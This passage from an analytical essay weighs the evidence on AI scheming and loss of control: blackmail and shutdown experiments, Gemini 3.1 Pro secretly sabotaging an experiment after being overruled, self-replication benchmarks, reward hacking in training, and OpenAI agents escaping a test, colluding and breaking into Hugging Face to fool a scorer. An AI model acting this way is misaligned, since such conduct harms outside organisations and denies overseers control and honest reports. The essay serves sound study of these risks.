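Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, think much of this work repeats an old mistake. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues compare the work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe much like a child and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and many people took this as proof that she could combine words to say something new.

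The psychologist Herb Terrace began with similar hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. But his recordings of Nim's sessions showed that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs they wanted to see. Nim's "sentence" of 16 signs was just "give", "orange", "me", "eat" and "you" in various orders. He seemed to have learned that he would eventually get the orange if he kept signing. After Terrace published these findings, funding for the research collapsed.

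Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on whether AI models "scheme", that is, secretly pursue goals their developers do not want. They say that researchers rely too much on anecdotes, often lack control conditions and have no agreed theory of what would count as scheming. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker online and falsely told him it was blind to get him to solve a test designed to keep out machines. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested the website and operated the browser for the model.

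They also object to describing models as "willing" to do harm or "pretending" to obey, because these words assume what the experiments should establish. They suggest replacing the sinister story with a harmless one that has the same structure. If researchers told a model to recommend one dessert but also that another was better, it might waver between the two, and nobody would see a threat to humanity. In their view, a model that has to finish its problems and also let itself be shut down may be wavering in much the same way. This is a good test of whether the sinister story is what makes the behavior seem threatening, but a model that wavers over desserts does not disable anything. An agent can cause damage through the way it resolves a conflict, even if the conflict was the researchers' fault.

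The comparison with apes fits the shutdown tests quite well. Like Terrace, the DeepMind researchers checked whether the experimenters' own instructions had produced the behaviour, and found that they largely had. The comparison fits the blackmail results less well, because those rates come from repeated runs rather than one memorable moment. Another important difference is that if the sceptics are right, Nim had no language, whereas the executive still receives the model's threatening email even if the model doesn't mean it.

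Uuk, Koivula and colleagues assessed the evidence more systematically in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), which graded 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. They asked whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered all of it, and would apply outside the laboratory. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence's quality, not an estimate of probability. None of the studies scored highly on whether its results would apply in real use. Three of the six authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned about these risks for years, so a wish to play down the dangers is unlikely to explain their caution.

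### Playing a familiar part

Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. The blackmail scenario resembles the plot of a thriller, with an affair, a deadline and a machine about to be switched off. As the argument about copied motives implies, a model trained on thousands of such stories may continue this one in the expected way.

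This explanation fits the models that wrote about the importance of self-preservation even though their successor shared their goals. It may also fit a University of California study in which models tried to preserve other models. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the models could be reproducing a human instinct to protect loved ones and even strangers, or that they could have a general aversion to harming other agents. Hendrycks expected AI systems to favour each other through kin selection, but these models had not gone through it, so imitation seems the more likely cause.

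Even if the behaviour is imitation, it could do harm when a company connects the model to its real email system. In that case, though, one remedy would be to give the model better characters to imitate.

### What retraining changed

In *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's researchers say they considered two possible causes of the blackmail. Post-training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or the model might have learned it in pre-training and post-training might have failed to remove it. They now think the second was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of ordinary chats without tool use.

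The researchers then compared different kinds of training by the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests, including one for blackmail. Training on examples of a model turning down similar temptations reduced the rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. When they rewrote these examples so that the model also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3 per cent. They got the same improvement from a data set one twenty-eighth of the size, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about the principles Claude should follow and on stories about admirable AI. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although none of this material resembled the test.

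*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to treat their own continued operation as worth preserving. In 36 test scenarios involving shutdown, replacement and similar threats, the models defended themselves most strongly if their training examples had given reasons for self-preservation, such as the loss of unfinished work. So a model can acquire something that looks like a survival motive from a suitable set of examples, without evolution.

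Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas Opus 4 had blackmailed in up to 96 per cent of runs. The company is reporting on its own products, and a perfect score on one test does not guarantee good behaviour in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell close to zero after training on invented situations that resembled the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models in situations very different from its training.

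Newer models may also recognise tests more easily. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's safety report on that model, which says the model can often tell a test from real use even when it does not mention this. But recognition alone probably does not explain a score of zero. In the 2025 experiment Claude blackmailed in 6.5 per cent of the runs it took to be tests, so a model that behaved the same way and recognised every test would still blackmail in about one run in 15. The retraining therefore seems to have changed the model's behaviour, at least in situations like this one. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks cannot yet rule out every scenario in which Claude might take catastrophic action on its own.

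### Sabotage in the 2026 models

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), by some of the researchers behind the blackmail study, reports on a search for other failures in newer models from six developers. In one scenario, the model works as a research assistant at an AI company. It has objected to an experiment because it thinks the experiment would remove another model's ability to say that it withdraws consent, but the project leader has overruled the objection.

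Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 of 20 runs. In 11 of them, it secretly made the experiment ineffective while presenting it as normal. Of the eleven other models tested in the same scenario, only the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 acted in secret, and it did so in one run. The others sometimes blocked or altered the work without permission, but told the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro also used sabotage in a separate scenario in which it faced shutdown itself.

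In the main scenario, the motive looks more like a moral objection than self-preservation. People cannot rely on an assistant that secretly overrules them whenever it disagrees, though this motive may make its behaviour more sympathetic. The researchers also found the opposite fault in some runs, where GPT-5.5 helped the founder of a failing company hide a suspicious payment from investors. In another run, it helped him and then secretly warned the investors.

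Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and adjusted them to particular models, so their figures aren't a sound basis for ranking the companies. Twenty runs is also a small sample, since a model that sabotaged its team in 10 per cent of cases would have about a 12 per cent chance of never doing so in 20 runs.

In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro said that it might be in a test, more often than any other model. It committed secret sabotage in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so this made little apparent difference. In the 2025 experiment, by contrast, Claude blackmailed far less often when it thought it was in a test. So researchers may have no single way to correct for models recognising tests.

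### Whether models can copy themselves

People can switch off a model that resists them as long as they control the computer it runs on. A model that could copy itself to other computers would be much harder to stop. The UK AI Security Institute measures the skills a model would need to copy itself this way with a set of tasks called RepliBench. Broadly, the model has to obtain money and computing power, get a copy of itself running and keep it running.

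The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for tasks that a model would need to do to copy itself. On 11 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled with the later ones. The tests take place in controlled settings that are simpler than what a model would face outside. A model that fails the separate tasks probably can't copy itself, but success at all of them would not prove that it can. The institute thought it unlikely that current models could copy themselves under real conditions, where they would have to complete all the stages in order without anyone noticing.

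Success at the separate tasks can be misleading in both directions. Suppose that copying takes four steps, and that each independently works half the time. The whole sequence then works 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent, of the time. If each step works 95 per cent of the time, the sequence works 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent, of the time. A model can therefore be fairly good at every step and still nearly always fail at the whole sequence, and further improvement at each step can then quite suddenly make it succeed much more often.

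Later tests of the whole sequence found such an increase. Within 12 months, success rose from 6 to 81 per cent for Anthropic's best models and from 0 to 33 per cent for OpenAI's, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. The experts Live Science consulted still thought it was too soon to panic. The steps in that study may not match the four in the calculation, and a high success rate in an experiment does not show how a model would fare against defenders looking for it.

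These figures measure capability, not motivation. The UK AI Security Institute, whose report covers models released up to October 2025, found no evidence that any had tried to copy itself spontaneously. Self-copying experiments, which Müller and colleagues cite in support of their warning, do show that one obstacle to feral AI is getting smaller, but the systems in them are still domesticated.

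## What AI agents did in real networks in 2026

The blackmail and shutdown experiments took place in invented companies, but in July 2026 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into a real one, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had asked them to do this, and OpenAI, which was testing how well the models could hack, had tried to keep them off the internet. They got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face by using login details exposed online and flaws in several pieces of software.

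The case is useful evidence about motive because investigators could read the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. OpenAI published its own report on 26 August. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), after spending six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

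### What the agents were pursuing

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, which proves that it broke in. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw does not lead to the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

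The agents were supposed to work alone, but from 8 July about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They used a message board they had improvised inside a service for installing software. One agent that was running out of time passed its notes to another with the same task, and the second agent then handed out hundreds of assignments.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They held off submitting them because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool this scorer. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to look for records that would show how the scorer worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI was not running such a check,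 so the agents could have had full marks from the start.

The investigators had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
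| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model assigned one main reason to each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions, as did Fortune (2026) in July, before either report came out. Either way, the agents were trying to pass the test. The difference matters for safety because finding a solution lets an agent cheat on one task, while understanding the scorer may let it cheat on all of them.

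The exact numbers should be read with some caution, because the model that labelled the data, GPT-5.6 Sol, also powered about 5 per cent of the attacking agents, and the investigators did not have time to check its labels in detail. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. However, most of the activity on the message board in the day or so before the attack was also about fooling the scorer, and the agents say so openly in many of the quoted messages.

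### Whether they sought survival or control

Neither report says that the agents wanted to preserve themselves or to dominate anyone. This is weaker evidence against such motives than it sounds, because Wijk and colleagues did not look for them. They ran twelve searches of the full set of about 1,300 transcripts, on subjects such as deceiving humans, tampering with records and helping other agents, but none on self-preservation or a wish for control. Their agreement with OpenAI also did not cover whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

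The findings count against a strong survival drive. Agents volunteered for experiments on the scorer that could crash them or ruin their chance of passing. A coordinator told one volunteer to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath". Another agent concluded "Sacrifice rational" while it still had a great deal of working time left.

Many of these volunteers believed they had spoiled their chances by seeing their flag too early. But an agent that still hoped to pass abandoned a risky experiment at the last minute to protect its score. So the agents seem to have valued staying in operation for what it let them achieve, as Omohundro and Bostrom would predict. Their behavior also resembles Bostrom's exception for a program whose copy will carry on its work.

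The agents did gather power, in that they gained access to more and more systems. Two-thirds of the sample sought infrastructure or login details that others could use too, and OpenAI's staff later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Omohundro's chess robot robs a bank for much the same reason, to get resources it can use. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping what it could do.

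Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, and those whose reactions Wijk and colleagues quote resisted little. One assumed that a server was overloaded and decided to wait. Another posted on the message board that its login no longer worked. But all the main coordinators of the attack had stopped running the day before, for reasons the investigators could not establish, so this shows little about how the agents would have responded with the coordinators still running.

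OpenAI had trained the main model, a research model it never meant to release, to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI thinks the habit spread to situations in which the agents were supposed to work alone. The agents' willingness to help one another looks like the favouritism between copies that Hendrycks expected from kin selection, but the training is a simpler explanation.

### What the training had rewarded

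OpenAI also reviewed the main model's training and found that it had rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it exactly and received the reward. In another, an agent had to post a message with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the computer it was running on, changed the time from there and was also rewarded.

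Such probing became more common over the course of one training run. This supports the argument that training produces goals nobody chose, though the cause was easier to explain here than in most versions of that argument. OpenAI wanted a model that solved problems and did not give up, but it did not always notice how the model had solved them, so it sometimes rewarded cheating along with persistence. Potato breeders have sometimes ended up with poisonous potatoes in a similar way. In the July test, agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the message board.

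### How the predictions held up

The critics of the evolutionary analogy said that harm from AI would not come from a drive to dominate, and nothing in either report contradicts them. Both reports are also consistent with Hawking's remark that the risk is competence and not malice. In a statement, OpenAI called the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", but the agents took those actions to score well on the tasks. They did not need to hate Hugging Face to act this way, because they had a target to reach and a reason to think that its computers would help.

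Like the chatbot that Thorstad questioned about curing cancer, the agents understood what people wanted. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to use email login details from a hacked system to ask a researcher for access to a private dataset, but most carried on. One wrote that the attack was out of scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it." The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did so.

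Those who warned about AI are therefore right that an AI can cause harm just by competently pursuing an ordinary goal, but the case does not show that it can cause a catastrophe this way. The agents downloaded some private data and four private collections of code, and Hugging Face removed the agents within days. Thorstad's objection that there is a large step between seeking power and disempowering humanity is still valid.

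The critics' predictions about safeguards held up less well. LeCun expected competent engineers to build them in and to correct a machine that misbehaved. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, but staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and decided they did not need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought down the service they were using as a message board, and staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff fixed the faults they had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents had a new message board the next day. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

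LeCun could reply that OpenAI had switched off safeguards. To measure the models' full abilities, it ran them without filters that it uses in its products. OpenAI says that restoring the instructions and software it gives customers can make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into systems during this test. If that applied equally to all 700 attackers, about seven would remain, too few to divide up the work as hundreds did. The figure is encouraging, but it comes from experiments OpenAI itself ran after the event. The closed test environment was also a safeguard, and it mattered more than usual because the others were off.

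### Other incidents, and the limits of company reports

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that the company had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency. The tests dated back to April. A model that is told to hack, in a test with a faulty boundary, may attack a real organisation while following its instructions. These breaches are therefore weaker evidence about motive than the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents knew they were going beyond their task.

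In August the UK AI Security Institute published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing. Wijk and colleagues also mention that other companies' agents have improvised message boards, so the July behaviour was probably not limited to one model. The Decoder reports that, by the time of the OpenAI case, METR had counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

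A count of these incidents cannot show how often agents misbehave, because nobody has published the number of runs in which they behaved well. Companies that monitor their agents closely will also have more incidents to report, and an agent that successfully hid its actions would not be counted. Several of the best-known cases come from hacking tests, in which a model is told to break into something and may be running without its usual restrictions. These cases are a poor guide to how the same model would behave on ordinary tasks such as booking a flight.

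Even the outside investigation depended on OpenAI, the company being investigated. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They could not run the main model themselves. They admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their decisions about the text. In late July, just before the investigation began, METR had asked for independent investigators to have much broader access, including to the models and their training data.

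### Which models people keep

Boudry and Friederich regard current AI systems as domesticated, because people decide which ones to keep. OpenAI made several such decisions after the attack. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage and of the models derived from it. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

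This is the kind of selection that Boudry and Friederich expect. Hendrycks argues that competition will push companies to release whatever performs best, but OpenAI, in a very competitive market, held back a new model because it did not stay within its limits. One decision does not refute him, since he is describing pressure over many years, and a company can release a shelved model after more training. OpenAI was also under intense scrutiny that autumn, and a company without that scrutiny might have chosen differently.

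Dropping a model does not necessarily remove the trait. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI says this model came from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September, but had different post-training. Similarly, a breeder who rejects one animal but keeps its close relatives may keep the fault, depending on where the fault came from. Selection also relies on tests to tell good models from bad ones, and the agents in July had spent days trying to defeat a test.

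Users can also affect which models survive. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. That April, the company had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. The protests were mostly about the model's warmth and users' attachment to it, and had little to do with safety.

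People resisted the shutdown of GPT-4o, so the model did not have to. Hendrycks predicts that systems will last if they are hard to remove, and users' affection can make a system hard to remove, just as dependence can. But this was still domestication, because people made every decision, and their resistance only delayed the model's retirement. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests, saying that about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. A model that most users preferred would have been much harder to withdraw, even if the company had found something seriously wrong with it.
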